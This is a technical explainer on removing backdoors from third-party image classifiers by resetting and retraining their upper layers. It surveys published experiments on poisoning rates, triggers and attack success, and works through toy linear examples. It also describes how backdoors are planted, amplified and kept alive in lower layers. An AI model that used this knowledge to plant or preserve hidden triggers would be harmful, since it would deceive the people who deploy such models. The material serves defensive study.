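# Replacing and retraining the upper layers of a third-party neural network to remove backdoors

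## What the procedure does and when it can work

Partial retraining is a way of reusing a neural network that someone else has trained. The user keeps the lower layers unchanged, resets the upper layers to random values and trains those upper layers on data they trust. Engineers routinely do something similar for reasons unrelated to security, because a network trained on one task often adapts well to another once it has a new final layer. The same procedure might also remove hidden behaviour that the supplier, or somebody upstream of the supplier, has planted in the weights. Resetting the upper layers removes any such behaviour stored there, but behaviour stored in the lower layers may well survive.

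### Layers, features and backdoors

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers from the layer below, computes weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and applies a fixed non-linear function to the results. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) writes layer i as a_i = φ_i(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i), where a_{i−1} is the output of the layer below, w_i the weights, b_i the constants (the biases) and φ_i the non-linear function. φ_i is often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each number in a layer's output comes from one "neuron", and a neuron that outputs zero is dormant for that input. The bottom layer receives the raw input, such as the pixels of a photograph. The top layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

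Training sets a network's weights by repeatedly adjusting them to lower the loss, a number that grows as the outputs depart from the correct answers. At each step, an algorithm measures the loss and computes the gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a small change in each weight. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A weight whose gradient is zero does not change, which causes much of the trouble with backdoors.

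A user can split the network between any two layers. The layers below the split, or cut, form a feature extractor, which turns an input into a vector of numbers called features. The layers above the cut form the head, which turns the features into an output. The head is usually a single linear layer, so each class score is a weighted sum of the features. Some suppliers deliver only the lower part, called an encoder, for others to build on. In the usual arrangement for images, as *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes it, a developer trains an encoder on a large set of unlabelled pictures, and the user attaches a classification head and trains mainly that head on a smaller labelled set.

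A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes a model give an attacker's chosen output when the input contains a particular pattern, word or phrase, called the trigger, and behave normally otherwise. The target class is the label the attacker wants for triggered inputs. Liu and colleagues reproduced one such attack on a face recogniser, where the trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses. The network identified every test face wearing them as one chosen person, and correctly identified 97.8% of ordinary faces.

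### The buyer's position

Testing on ordinary data won't reveal the backdoor to a buyer, because the model performs well on that data, as the 97.8% shows. Inspecting the weights helps little, because they are a long list of numbers with nothing to mark which ones serve the advertised task.

Training a replacement from scratch would avoid any backdoor in the supplier's weights, but buyers usually turn to a third party because they cannot afford to do that. In 2018, Liu and colleagues reported that training the image network AlexNet from scratch could take more than six days, while further training from the supplier's weights finished within an hour. Newer models also take much longer to train from scratch than to adapt. Zhang and colleagues consider users who train only the last few layers because their devices lack the memory to compute gradients for a whole encoder. These users also lack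 the pre-training data, which providers tend not to share. Replacing the upper layers is roughly what they would do anyway, so any security it brought would require almost no extra work.

Zhang and colleagues list three ways for a backdoor to get into an encoder, only the first of which involves a dishonest supplier: the supplier plants it, a third party adds it to a clean encoder and uploads the result to a sharing site such as Hugging Face, or a data provider adds poisoned examples to an honest developer's training set. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) had already singled out the third kind of attack, in which poisoned pre-training data leave an effect that persists after the user trains further on clean data. Zhang and colleagues also consider poison in the user's own labelled data. Partial retraining does not help in that case, because a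 new head trained on triggered examples learns the backdoor again. The procedure therefore needs trusted data, meaning examples the user has reason to believe are free of triggers.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) warns that users may be unable to audit a model's weights as they would open-source code, and that backdoors can persist through later fine-tuning. It advises designers to treat models as untrusted components, and lists pruning, retraining and fine-tuning as ways to clean a model once someone has detected a backdoor. In October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a set of security controls in preparation, still drew on that 2025 edition. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), jointly with agencies of seven other countries, recommends using trusted sources, checking provenance and testing performance.

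A buyer who replaces layers as a precaution faces a harder problem than the one NIST describes. No one has detected a backdoor, so the buyer has no known trigger to test the model against afterwards.

### The variants

In every version of the procedure, the buyer first chooses a cut, the point that divides the lower layers from the upper ones. For the layers on each side, the buyer then decides whether to keep the supplier's values or re-initialise them, and whether to train the layers or freeze them (exclude them from updates). *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) compares several of these combinations, and *PBP* (2024), a paper on malware classifiers, sets out the same ones side by side.

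| Variant | Feature extractor | Head at the start | What the buyer trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | Supplier's, frozen | Supplier's, if there is one | Last linear layer |
| New head on a frozen extractor | Supplier's, frozen | Random | Head |
| Several new upper layers | Supplier's up to the cut, frozen | Random | Every layer above the cut |
| New head, then full fine-tuning ("FT-init") | Supplier's as a starting point | Random | Everything |
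| New frozen head ("FE-tuning") | Supplier's as a starting point | Random, never updated | Extractor only |

The literature does not clearly distinguish the first two rows. A bare encoder has no existing head, so "linear probing" means training a new one. With a complete classifier, linear probing can instead start from the supplier's last layer, so nothing is discarded. This difference can determine whether a backdoor survives.

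Replacing more of the upper layers discards more of whatever the supplier put in, but it also leaves the buyer more to retrain with a limited amount of trusted data. Replacing every layer would mean training from scratch, which the procedure is meant to avoid.

In FT-init, the random head gives wrong scores at first, so the early gradients change the extractor too. How much it changes depends on what fitting ordinary data requires, which may be very little. FE-tuning instead keeps the final layer fixed at random values and trains the extractor beneath it. Min and colleagues came to this method after tuning the extractor under the supplier's own frozen head and finding that the old head kept the features roughly in place. With a fixed random head, the extractor has to move each class's features to wherever the random weights give the right answer. In their tests at low poisoning rates (the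 share of training examples that carry the trigger), FE-tuning removed far more of the backdoor behaviour than FT-init did, but lost some accuracy.

### What reaches the new head

The new head's only input is the features from the frozen extractor. If g is the extractor and h is the head, the finished model computes h(g(x)). Suppose a triggered picture x* has the same features as some ordinary picture x of the target class, so that g(x*) = g(x). Then h(g(x*)) = h(g(x)) for every possible h, regardless of how many layers the head has, which random values it started from, or how much clean data the buyer had. Any head that classifies x correctly therefore also puts x* in the target class.

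The same holds for groups of inputs. If triggered inputs have the same distribution of features as the target class, the new head classifies them as that class at a rate equal to its accuracy on the class, so improving that accuracy makes the backdoor more reliable.

The features of a triggered input seldom match those of an ordinary target-class input exactly, but a linear head will still assign both to the target class if their features are close enough. The head's score for class c on features z is w_c·z + b_c, so target class t leads a rival class c by (w_t − w_c)·z + (b_t − b_c). Moving from z to another vector z* at distance e changes this lead by (w_t − w_c)·(z* − z), since the biases cancel. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the change is at most ‖w_t − w_c‖ × e. So if the target class leads every rival class c by more than this amount on an ordinary target-class input, the head also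 assigns any triggered input whose features are within distance e to the target class.

This is a worst-case bound. Most shifts of length e change the gap by less, and a shift at right angles to w_t − w_c does not change it at all. A small e is not always a problem, because a head with very large weights can separate points that lie close together. But the trusted data contain no triggered inputs, so training gives no signal to draw a boundary there. For a head with several layers, the largest factor by which the head can stretch a distance replaces ‖w_t − w_c‖ in the bound. That factor may be large, so a near-match guarantees less, but with an exact match (e = 0) the gap still cannot change.

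The argument is weaker when the buyer also trains the extractor, because g itself can then change. It still applies in part, since the loss on clean data has no term that moves triggered inputs away from the target class. Any separation is a side effect of other changes.

An attacker can produce matching features on purpose, but they also seem to arise without deliberate effort. Min and colleagues plotted the features of a small image classifier whose trigger was a faint pattern blended into the whole picture. When 10% of the training images contained the trigger, the triggered inputs formed a separate group, but at 1% they were mixed in with the target class. The plots reduce several hundred dimensions to two, so they are poor evidence about exact distances, though the failure of linear probing at the lower rate is consistent with this mixing.

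### Three features, three outcomes

In a toy model of the cut between extractor and head, the extractor produces three features, with ordinary inputs of class A at (1,0,0) and ordinary inputs of class B at (0,1,0). The attacker's target is B, and the head has no biases. The head classifies an input with features z as A when d·z > 0, where d = w_A − w_B = (d₁, d₂, d₃) is the difference between its two weight vectors. It is accurate on ordinary inputs when d₁ > 0 and d₂ < 0. The value of d₃ can be anything, because the third feature is zero for every ordinary input.

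If the trigger moves an A input from (1,0,0) to (0,1,0), the head computes d₂, which is negative in every accurate head, and answers B. Re-initialising the head therefore does not remove the backdoor. The trigger also works if it moves the input only close to (0,1,0). For example, if a retrained head has d = (4, −4, 0), it scores B above A by 4 on ordinary B inputs. The length of d is about 5.66, so the head labels as B every feature vector within 4/5.66, or about 0.71, of (0,1,0), which is half the distance between the two classes.

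Suppose the trigger sends every input, whatever its class, to (0,0,10). The score gap is then 10 × d₃, and training on clean data does not determine d₃. With the standard classification loss, each example's gradient for the weight joining feature j to class c is (p_c − y_c) × z_j, where p_c is the probability the model gives to class c and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Clean inputs have z₃ = 0, so the gradient for the third feature's weights is zero and they keep their random starting values. If one random seed sets these weights to 0.3 for A and −0.2 for B, a triggered input scores 3 for A and −2 for B, so all triggered inputs are classified as A. If another seed sets them to −0.1 and 0.4, all triggered inputs are classified as B. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, scales both weights by the same factor, so it does not change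 which is larger.

The attacker can no longer choose the label here, but the trigger still overrides the true content of the input. With two classes, the trigger produces the original target label for half of all seeds, and with ten equally treated classes, for about a tenth. Anyone who can query the finished model can find out which label the trigger produces by submitting one triggered input.

Partial retraining handles the third possibility well. In this case, the trigger leaves the evidence for A in place and raises the third component from 0 to 1, changing (1,0,0) to (1,0,1). The supplier's head has d = (4, −4, −20), so the gap for a triggered A is 4 − 20 = −16, and the head outputs B solely because of the large third weight.

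If the buyer continues training this head on clean data, the third weight stays at −20, because the third feature is always zero and so the weight's gradient is too. The first weight grows, but more and more slowly, because the head already classifies clean data well. With equal numbers of A and B and a learning rate of 1, it would take on the order of e²⁰ steps, nearly half a billion, to climb from 4 to 20 and cancel the backdoor. Weight decay would cancel it sooner by shrinking the third weight, since no gradient opposes the decay there. At a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0005, shrinking that weight from −20 to −4 takes about 320,000 steps, still far more than anyone would run for a quick clean-up.

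If the buyer re-initialises the head instead, the −20 is gone at once. With the less favourable of the two seeds above, the new d₃ is −0.1 − 0.4 = −0.5. Once training has brought d₁ back to 4, the triggered input has a gap of 3.5 and is correctly classified as A. The trigger still switches on the third feature in the extractor, but the buyer has cut that feature's connection to class B.

With any number of features, every update to a linear head is a combination of feature vectors from the training data, so training never changes the part of the weights at right angles to all of those vectors. Linear probing preserves the supplier's response to a trigger in those directions, while a new head replaces it with a random one. In practice, the feature vectors of a thousand trusted images may well have at least a small component in every direction. The gradient is then small rather than zero, and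 the supplier's weights fade during training.

Liu and colleagues gave this explanation for whole networks in 2018. They found neurons that were dormant on clean inputs and active on triggered ones, and noted that gradient descent leaves the weights of such neurons unchanged even when the buyer trains every layer. Their measurements partly support this. Full fine-tuning cut backdoor success rates only from 77% to 43.5% in a speech recogniser and from 99.1% to 92.1% in a traffic-sign detector, but it completely removed the sunglasses backdoor. They also built backdoored networks in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons, so dormancy is common but not universal. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) gives a broader reason why plain fine-tuning is weak: a backdoored model already fits clean data well, so the loss is small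 and the weights barely move, whether or not the neurons are dormant. The two explanations are compatible, and the toy head shows both effects.

Some defences are designed to supply the missing gradient. Min and colleagues re-initialise the head, then train the whole network with a penalty proportional to the inner product of the new and old head weights, while holding the overall size of the weights fixed. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey, lists this method among the main fine-tuning defences. In the toy model, the penalty pushes d₃ from its old value of −20 towards positive numbers, even though no clean input activates the third feature.

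A more recent method, in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), treats a trigger as a shift added to the features just before the last linear layer. It estimates the shift, adds it to the features of clean examples and trains the model to still give the correct label. For the trigger that moves (1,0,0) to (1,0,1), this gives the head the example it lacked, the point (1,0,1) with the label A. For the trigger that moves A onto (0,1,0), the head would have to label the same point both A and B, which is impossible, so only a change in the extractor could help.

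### Measuring success

Researchers judge the result by clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly, and attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. Zhang and colleagues define attack success rate only over inputs whose true class is not the target. Without that exclusion, a flawless model on ten equally common classes would have an attack success rate of 10%, because it would correctly classify triggered inputs from the target class.

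Neither clean accuracy nor attack success rate means much alone. Attackers want a backdoored model to keep its clean accuracy high, as the sunglasses example shows. A classifier that gives every input the same non-target label has an attack success rate of 0%, but it is useless. Some published defences lower attack success but also lose a lot of clean accuracy. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) reports that RNP, a pruning defence, cut the success rate of a blended-pattern attack from 99.5% to 0% on the CIFAR-10 set of small images, but lowered clean accuracy by 19.5 points, from about 92% to 72%. Min and colleagues report that FE-tuning on the larger Tiny-ImageNet set reduced average attack success from 95.4% to 0.01% and clean accuracy from 85.2% to 71.5%. Some buyers might accept that loss of accuracy to remove a backdoor.

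Attack success rate and clean accuracy together can still miss a failure, as the trigger that sends every input to (0,0,10) shows. With a seed that labels all triggered inputs A, the attack success rate for target B is 0% and clean accuracy is perfect, but every triggered input from class B is misclassified. With the other seed, the attack success rate is 100%. Averaging over many seeds would give about 50%, a rate that no individual model has. Reporting results for each seed, along with accuracy on triggered inputs, would show both the difference between seeds and the misclassified inputs.

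All of this assumes that the experimenter knows the trigger, but the buyer doesn't know it and can measure only accuracy on clean inputs before deploying the model.

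## Poisoned image classifiers with one, three or five top layers replaced

### A traffic-sign network with new upper layers

In an early test of the procedure, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, adapted a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs to Swedish ones. The US data set had 8,612 images in three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The network had five convolutional layers, which pass small filters over the picture to pick out local patterns, followed by three fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer below. The trigger was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. Each triggered training image had a randomly chosen wrong label, because the attack was meant to cause errors but not any particular error. The trained US network classified 86.4% of ordinary US signs correctly, but only 1.3%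 of triggered ones.

Gu and colleagues then adapted the backdoored network to Swedish signs, as a buyer would. They kept the convolutional layers, widened the last layer from three outputs to five to fit the Swedish classes, set all three fully connected layers to random values and trained them on clean Swedish signs. For comparison, they did the same with a US network trained without the backdoor. They also tested versions in which they strengthened the backdoor by multiplying the input weights of its trigger-detecting neurons by a factor k.

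| Origin of the convolutional layers | Accuracy on ordinary Swedish signs | Accuracy on triggered Swedish signs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, k = 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| Backdoored, k = 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored, k = 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The trigger lowered the accuracy of the unstrengthened backdoored network by 13.3 points. It lowered the honest network's accuracy by only 2.5 points, presumably because the square hides part of the sign, so about 11 points of the loss come from the backdoor. (The 25% drop in the paper's abstract fits a comparison of the k = 20 network with the honest one.) On mandatory signs, the trigger lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 22 points and the honest one's by 5, but on warning signs the drops were 23 and 17 points. A buyer testing on clean data would have had no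 warning, because the backdoored network did slightly better there than the honest one.

The backdoor partly survives because of neurons in the last convolutional layer. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons there that were active only when the trigger was present, and the same neurons responded to the trigger on Swedish signs. Much as with the third feature in the toy model, the new head's weights on these neurons stay close to their random starting values, so the trigger adds a more or less arbitrary amount to each class score.

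The toy model also shows why amplification helps the attacker. With the retrained head d = (4, −4, −0.5), a triggered A input at (1, 0, z) has a gap of 4 − 0.5z, so it is classified correctly at z = 1 but misclassified once z exceeds 8. Amplifying by the factor k raises z. Amplification also lowered accuracy on ordinary signs, so the amplified neurons must have been somewhat active on them. At k = 10 the loss is small enough that a buyer with no backdoor-free network for comparison could easily miss it.

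This experiment measures lost accuracy. It cannot give an attack success rate because the Swedish task had different classes and the attack had no fixed target. A buyer who retrains the network for the supplier's own task can run a clearer test, since the target class still exists.

### Three new layers for the same task

Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Trap and Replace*, ran that test as a control for their own defence. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, and WRN16-1, a network with 13 convolutional layers and one fully connected layer on top. The attacker had poisoned 10% of these pictures. Wang and colleagues trained the network normally on this data, froze the lowest 11 layers, re-initialised the top three and trained those on 2,500 clean pictures, equal to 5% of the training set.

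| Trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise | 100% | 99.99% | 89.3% | 85.1% |
| Watermark | 99.6% | 51.87% | 89.5% | 84.3% |
| Ramp signal | 99.9% | 26.96% | 89.3% | 84.0% |
| Small patch, labels left correct | 90.4% | 45.81% | 86.4% | 84.3% |

The new layers removed none of the noise backdoor and between half and three-quarters of the others, and they lowered clean accuracy by two to five points. Even in the best result, the attacker still controlled how more than a quarter of the triggered pictures were classified. The differences between triggers may partly reflect the choice of random seed, but Wang and colleagues report the spread over repeated runs only for their full defence.

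They plotted the frozen features for the noise trigger, whose target class was "airplane". Triggered pictures of automobiles lay among the ordinary airplanes, away from the other automobiles. No new head can help when the features are mixed like this. The success rate of 99.99% is higher than the network's accuracy on ordinary pictures, which suggests that the triggered automobiles lie further inside the airplane region than many real airplanes do. Min and colleagues, using a different network and trigger, saw such mixing at a poisoning rate of 1% but not at 10%, so a high poisoning rate evidently does not guarantee that the features stay separate.

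The attackers in this experiment only poisoned the training data, without targeting the lower layers, but ordinary training still spread the backdoor to layers below the replaced ones. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) introduced attacks that deliberately place the backdoor in the lower layers so that it survives transfer to a new task.

### Training that keeps the backdoor near the top

The defence that Wang and colleagues propose changes the original training so that replacement works afterwards. They attach a second head at the cut, next to the classification head, and train it to redraw the input picture from the features. The whole network trains on the poisoned data with the combined loss

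L = L_clf + λ₁ L_rec, where L_rec = ‖x̂ − x‖₂ + λ₂ TV(x̂).

L_clf is the usual classification loss, x is the picture and x̂ is its redrawn version. TV, the total variation, grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it discourages speckled drawings. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ were 10 and 0.1. After this training, the defender discards the drawing head, re-initialises the classification head and trains it on the trusted pictures while the lower layers stay frozen.

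Wang and colleagues' explanation is that redrawing a picture requires detailed visual information, which stops the lower layers from relying on the trigger as a shortcut. A short calculation makes this more exact. If the extractor gave a triggered automobile x* and an airplane x identical features, the drawing head would produce the same picture r for both. By the triangle inequality, the two drawing errors, ‖r − x‖ and ‖r − x*‖, would add up to at least ‖x − x*‖, the distance between the pictures. That distance is large because an automobile and an airplane differ in most of their pixels, so the extractor can lower the loss only by giving them different features.

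The calculation allows for features that respond to the trigger as well as the automobile. Some evidently did, because the original classification head still sent 99.96% of noise-triggered pictures to the target class before the replacement. The special training changed where the network turned the trigger into a prediction. In the toy model, it moves triggered inputs from (0,1,0), where every accurate head fails, to something like (1,0,1), where a new head usually succeeds.

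The measurements fit this account. With the special training, replacing the same three layers cut attack success to 0.72% for the noise, 12.01% for the watermark, 0.01% for the ramp signal and 5.37% for the patch. Without the replacement, all four rates stayed between 92% and 99.96%, so neither the training nor the replacement is enough alone. Wang and colleagues also varied λ₁ for the noise trigger. Attack success after replacement was 99.99% at λ₁ = 0, 53.77% at 1 and 0.74% at 10. At 20 it was 1.04%, and clean accuracy had dropped from 84.0% to 81.4%. The clean-up step was identical each time, so the large differences in attack success come from what the lower layers had already learned.

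Across ten triggers on CIFAR-10, average attack success fell from 98.0% to 4.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 88.5% to 82.9%. On a dataset of German traffic signs, accuracy fell by about one point and attack success was 1.4%.

The 12% for the watermark is too high to be ordinary error. If clean accuracy is 80% and mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 2% of pictures from other classes would be assigned to the target class without any backdoor. The excess may be a remnant of the backdoor, or the watermark may hide enough of the picture to cause misclassifications. Testing the same watermark on a network trained only on clean data would distinguish between the two explanations.

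All these rates measure only the trigger used in training. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) applied fine-tuning and two other defences to backdoored image classifiers until the original trigger worked no better than chance. They then searched for other small changes to the picture that shifted its features in the same direction as the original trigger, and these succeeded more than 90% of the time. The success rate alone proves little, because such optimised changes can also fool networks that have no backdoor, so they also measured how closely the changes followed the backdoor's direction in feature space. They did not test head replacement, which discards the old head's response to that direction. But a frozen extractor still produces the shift, and a low success rate for one trigger does not show how a new head responds to others that produce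 a similar shift.

### The price of replacing more layers

Wang and colleagues also varied how many top layers they replaced, using the special training each time. They tested four triggers: the faint noise, the watermark, a pattern blended into the whole picture, and a smooth pattern without sharp edges.

| Top layers replaced | Attack success, lowest to highest | Clean accuracy, lowest to highest | Average clean accuracy |
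|---|---|---|---|
| One | 96.0% to 99.99% | 87.5% to 88.0% | 87.8% |
| Three | 0.7% to 12.7% | 80.0% to 84.0% | 82.9% |
| Five | 0.4% to 13.8% | 73.5% to 77.4% | 75.0% |

Replacing three layers instead of one lowered accuracy by about 5 points and average attack success by 91 points. Replacing five instead of three lowered accuracy by another 8 points but average attack success by less than 2, and attack success for the watermark did not fall at all. Three layers was clearly the best of the depths tested for this network and this amount of trusted data.

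Replacing one layer failed even with the special training. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the size of the head, because a single fully connected layer is too small to trap the backdoor. Such a layer can only compute weighted sums of the features, so most of the conversion of a trigger into evidence for the target class has to happen in the layers beneath it. This is a problem for buyers, who commonly replace only one layer. *Regula Sub-rosa* notes that Google's and Facebook's tutorials on transfer learning suggested retraining only the last layer.

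Each row of the table needs its own training run because the drawing head sits at the cut, so the lower layers differ between rows. The table therefore doesn't show what happens when a buyer cuts one finished network at different heights. Wang and colleagues tested only the three-layer replacement on a normally trained network. Replacing more layers of such a network might remove more of the backdoor, if the triggered and target-class features converge only in the layers being replaced, but the table doesn't test this. The accuracy loss probably generalizes better, since its main cause is the shortage of data for training the new layers.

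The amount of trusted data had a very different effect on accuracy than on the backdoor. With the special training and three new layers, Wang and colleagues obtained these results for the noise trigger:

| Clean pictures for the new layers | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.77% | 72.0% |
| 500 | 0.56% | 77.0% |
| 1,250 | 0.41% | 83.3% |
| 2,500 | 0.74% | 84.0% |

Attack success hardly changed with the number of trusted pictures, which makes sense if discarding the old layers removes the backdoor. The pictures are used to rebuild the classifier, and most of the benefit came from the first 1,250. A buyer with more data could presumably replace more layers and still rebuild the classifier well, though Wang and colleagues did not vary the amount of data and the number of layers together.

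*Introduction to Computer Vision*, a 2026 textbook, compares three ways of learning a new task from 30 images in a small demonstration with no backdoor involved. Averaged over eight seeds, training from scratch gave 63.6% accuracy, training a new linear classifier on frozen layers gave 69.5%, and full fine-tuning, with very small changes to the lower layers, gave 76.7%. With this little data, someone who cared only about accuracy would choose fine-tuning, which keeps all the supplier's layers below the new classifier and changes the lower ones very little.

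### What a cooperating supplier could do

A buyer who has only the finished model cannot use the special training, because it requires the supplier's poisoned training set. Wang and colleagues say this themselves, and they designed the method for someone who trains their own network on data from untrusted sources and also has a small clean set. If the supplier handed over the training set, the buyer could run the whole method, but would have to do the full training that buying a model was supposed to avoid.

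An honest supplier with doubts about its data could do the compute-intensive training with the drawing head, deliver the lower layers and tell the buyer where the cut is. The buyer would then add a new head and train it on trusted data. The supplier should leave out its own classification head, or at least warn against using it, because it contains the trapped backdoor, which works as well for the attacker as before. The method also lowered accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, to 83.9% from 89.8% with normal training.

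This arrangement protects against poisoned data but not against a dishonest supplier, who could claim to have used the special training and deliver any network. The buyer could check part of the claim by training a drawing head on the frozen features and inspecting its drawings. Bad drawings would be a reason for suspicion, but good drawings of clean pictures would show only that the extractor keeps clean pictures apart. It might still map triggered pictures onto the target class.

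### Where in the network the backdoor lies

If a buyer knew where triggered pictures start to resemble the target class, they could place the cut below that point. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, followed triggered pictures through ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 networks under six attacks. At each layer they averaged the features of ordinary target-class pictures, then measured the cosine similarity between that average and the features of other pictures. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths.

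In the second half of the network, ordinary target-class pictures moved towards the class average before triggered pictures did. The two therefore differed most at a late layer, which Jebreel and colleagues call the critical layer, and the difference often shrank again before the output. For a small square trigger on German traffic signs, the difference had almost vanished in the features just below the final classifier. A detector that flagged pictures with unusually low similarity to the class average caught 1.3% of triggered pictures when it used those features, and 99.99% when it used the critical layer and its neighbours.

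So a buyer who replaced only the final classifier in that network would be training it on features where triggered pictures point in nearly the same direction as pictures of the target class. The backdoor would very probably survive, although Jebreel and colleagues did not retrain any layers to test this. Replacing more layers would give the new ones features in which triggered pictures still differ from the target class. This difference is necessary for removing the backdoor but not sufficient, because a triggered picture can differ from the target class without resembling its true class.

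The block at which the features merge varies between attacks. Jebreel and colleagues divided ResNet18 into ten blocks and ran the detector on one block at a time. For an attack that slightly warps the picture, the detector caught 98% of triggered pictures at block eight, 60% at block nine and none at block ten, the output. For an attack whose trigger changes from picture to picture, it still caught 99% at block nine. A new output layer would therefore be trained on quite different features in the two cases.

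Clean data alone are enough to estimate the critical layer. Jebreel and colleagues look for the layer where clean images of a class move most towards the class average. The critical layer was usually that layer or one of the two before it, with the exception of the warping attack on MobileNetV2. A buyer could repeat the measurement for every class and replace the layers from the lowest candidate upward, but this use is untested.

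### Why a critical layer may not be the only one

Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, located backdoors by exchanging layers between two networks. They trained a network on clean data, then trained a copy of it further on poisoned data. They put each clean layer in turn into the poisoned copy and recorded how far attack success fell. They then moved poisoned layers into the clean network, starting with those whose replacement had reduced attack success the most, until its attack success rate nearly matched the poisoned copy's, usually reaching 95% of it. They call the layers they moved backdoor-critical.

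The critical layers were usually a minority, mostly in the upper part of the network. In a small classifier of clothing pictures, one fully connected layer was critical, apparently the lower of the two, so a buyer who replaced only the last layer would have kept it. In ResNet18, about 9% of layers were critical for fixed patterns, always including the last layer. The share rose to 41% for triggers that vary from picture to picture. For a photo filter applied to the whole picture, it was 7%, or three convolutional layers, and the last layer was not critical. A low learning rate and long training by the attacker raised the number of critical layers from about five layers to ten.

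The result for fixed patterns seems to conflict with the finding of Wang and colleagues that a new last layer leaves attack success above 96%, but the two studies trained their networks and replaced layers differently. Zhuang and colleagues added the backdoor to a network that already worked well on clean data, which may have required little change in the lower layers. Wang and colleagues trained on poisoned data from the start, so the backdoor could affect every layer. A supplier can use either method. Zhuang and colleagues also took their replacement layer from the clean network and did not retrain it, whereas a buyer would train a new layer on features from the backdoored extractor.

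Exchanging one layer shows whether the backdoor depends on that layer when the others are unchanged. When a lower layer detects the trigger and an upper layer turns the detection into the target label, removing either one stops the attack, so both count as critical. Replacing the upper layer leaves the trigger detector in place, as in the Swedish sign network.

Several layers can also contribute to the backdoor in parallel. ResNet18 has connections that add a block's output to its input, so several blocks can affect the same features. Suppose that, for a picture of class A, the network's score for A is 4 higher than its score for class B, and that each of two poisoned blocks lowers this lead by 6 when the trigger is present. With both blocks poisoned, the lead is 4 − 12 = −8, and the network answers B. Cleaning only one block gives a lead of 4 − 6 = −2, so the network still answers B. Exchanging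 one block at a time would therefore suggest that neither block matters, even though cleaning both restores the correct answer. Zhuang and colleagues allow for such combinations by adding poisoned layers to the clean network cumulatively, although they choose the order from the results of single exchanges.

They also found that layers outside the critical set can carry a backdoor. They studied federated learning, in which many devices train copies of one model and a server combines them. When malicious devices poisoned only non-critical layers of ResNet18, the attack succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 90% when they poisoned the same number of critical layers. In VGG19, poisoning non-critical layers gave a success rate of only 3%. Gu and colleagues found that even the first layer of a handwritten-digit network had filters dedicated to recognising the trigger. Any partial retraining that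 keeps the supplier's first layer would keep those filters.

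## Poisoning rate and the choice of which part to retrain

In most of the experiments above, 10% of the training pictures carried the trigger. An attacker who can add only a few pictures to someone else's data set will usually reach a much lower rate, and backdoors planted at low rates are harder for the buyer to remove. Min and colleagues poisoned training sets at rates from 0.5% to 20%, then compared ways of dividing the retraining between the extractor and the head.

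### Linear probing at high and low rates

The experiments used ResNet-18, whose head is a single linear layer, trained on CIFAR-10 under four attacks. BadNet stamps a small checkerboard in a corner of each poisoned picture. Blended mixes a faint cartoon pattern into the whole picture, and SSBA adds a nearly invisible pattern that differs from picture to picture. LC (label-consistent) alters only pictures that already belong to the target class, so no label looks wrong. Its poisoning rate cannot exceed 10% on CIFAR-10, because each class makes up a tenth of the data. The buyer had 1,000 trusted pictures, or 2% of the training set.

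At poisoning rates of 10% and above, linear probing brought attack success below 5% for every trigger and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Full fine-tuning also worked, though slightly less well. At 5%, both methods removed the LC backdoor but failed against the other three, and at lower rates they failed in almost every case. The same pattern appeared in two larger networks and on German traffic signs.

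The averages below cover all four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%. They come from the paper's results table because the improvements given in its text are larger than the table supports.

| What the buyer retrained | Average attack success | Lowest to highest | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.94% | 50.20% to 100% | 94.68% |
| Last layer (linear probing) | 90.91% | 51.67% to 100% | 94.35% |
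| Everything (full fine-tuning) | 74.36% | 12.69% to 99.96% | 92.61% |
| New head, then everything (FT-init) | 52.60% | 6.69% to 96.16% | 93.64% |
| Extractor only, under a new frozen head (FE-tuning) | 15.11% | 2.50% to 64.97% | 91.81% |

Linear probing slightly raised the attack success rate in five of the eight cases and left it at 100% in the other three.

Min and colleagues attribute this to entanglement. In their plots for the Blended trigger, the features of triggered pictures mixed with those of ordinary target-class pictures at a 1% poisoning rate but not at 10%. A linear head can reassign triggered pictures if their features occupy a separate region, but not if they lie among those of the target class's ordinary pictures.

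They do not explain why the rate has this effect. One possible reason, though this is conjecture, is the number of triggered pictures relative to ordinary pictures of the target class. At 10%, the network trains on about 5,000 triggered pictures, roughly as many as there are ordinary pictures of the target class, so fitting them may shape the features about as strongly as fitting a whole class does. At 0.5% there are about 250, and the smallest change that fits them may be to give them features like those of the target class.

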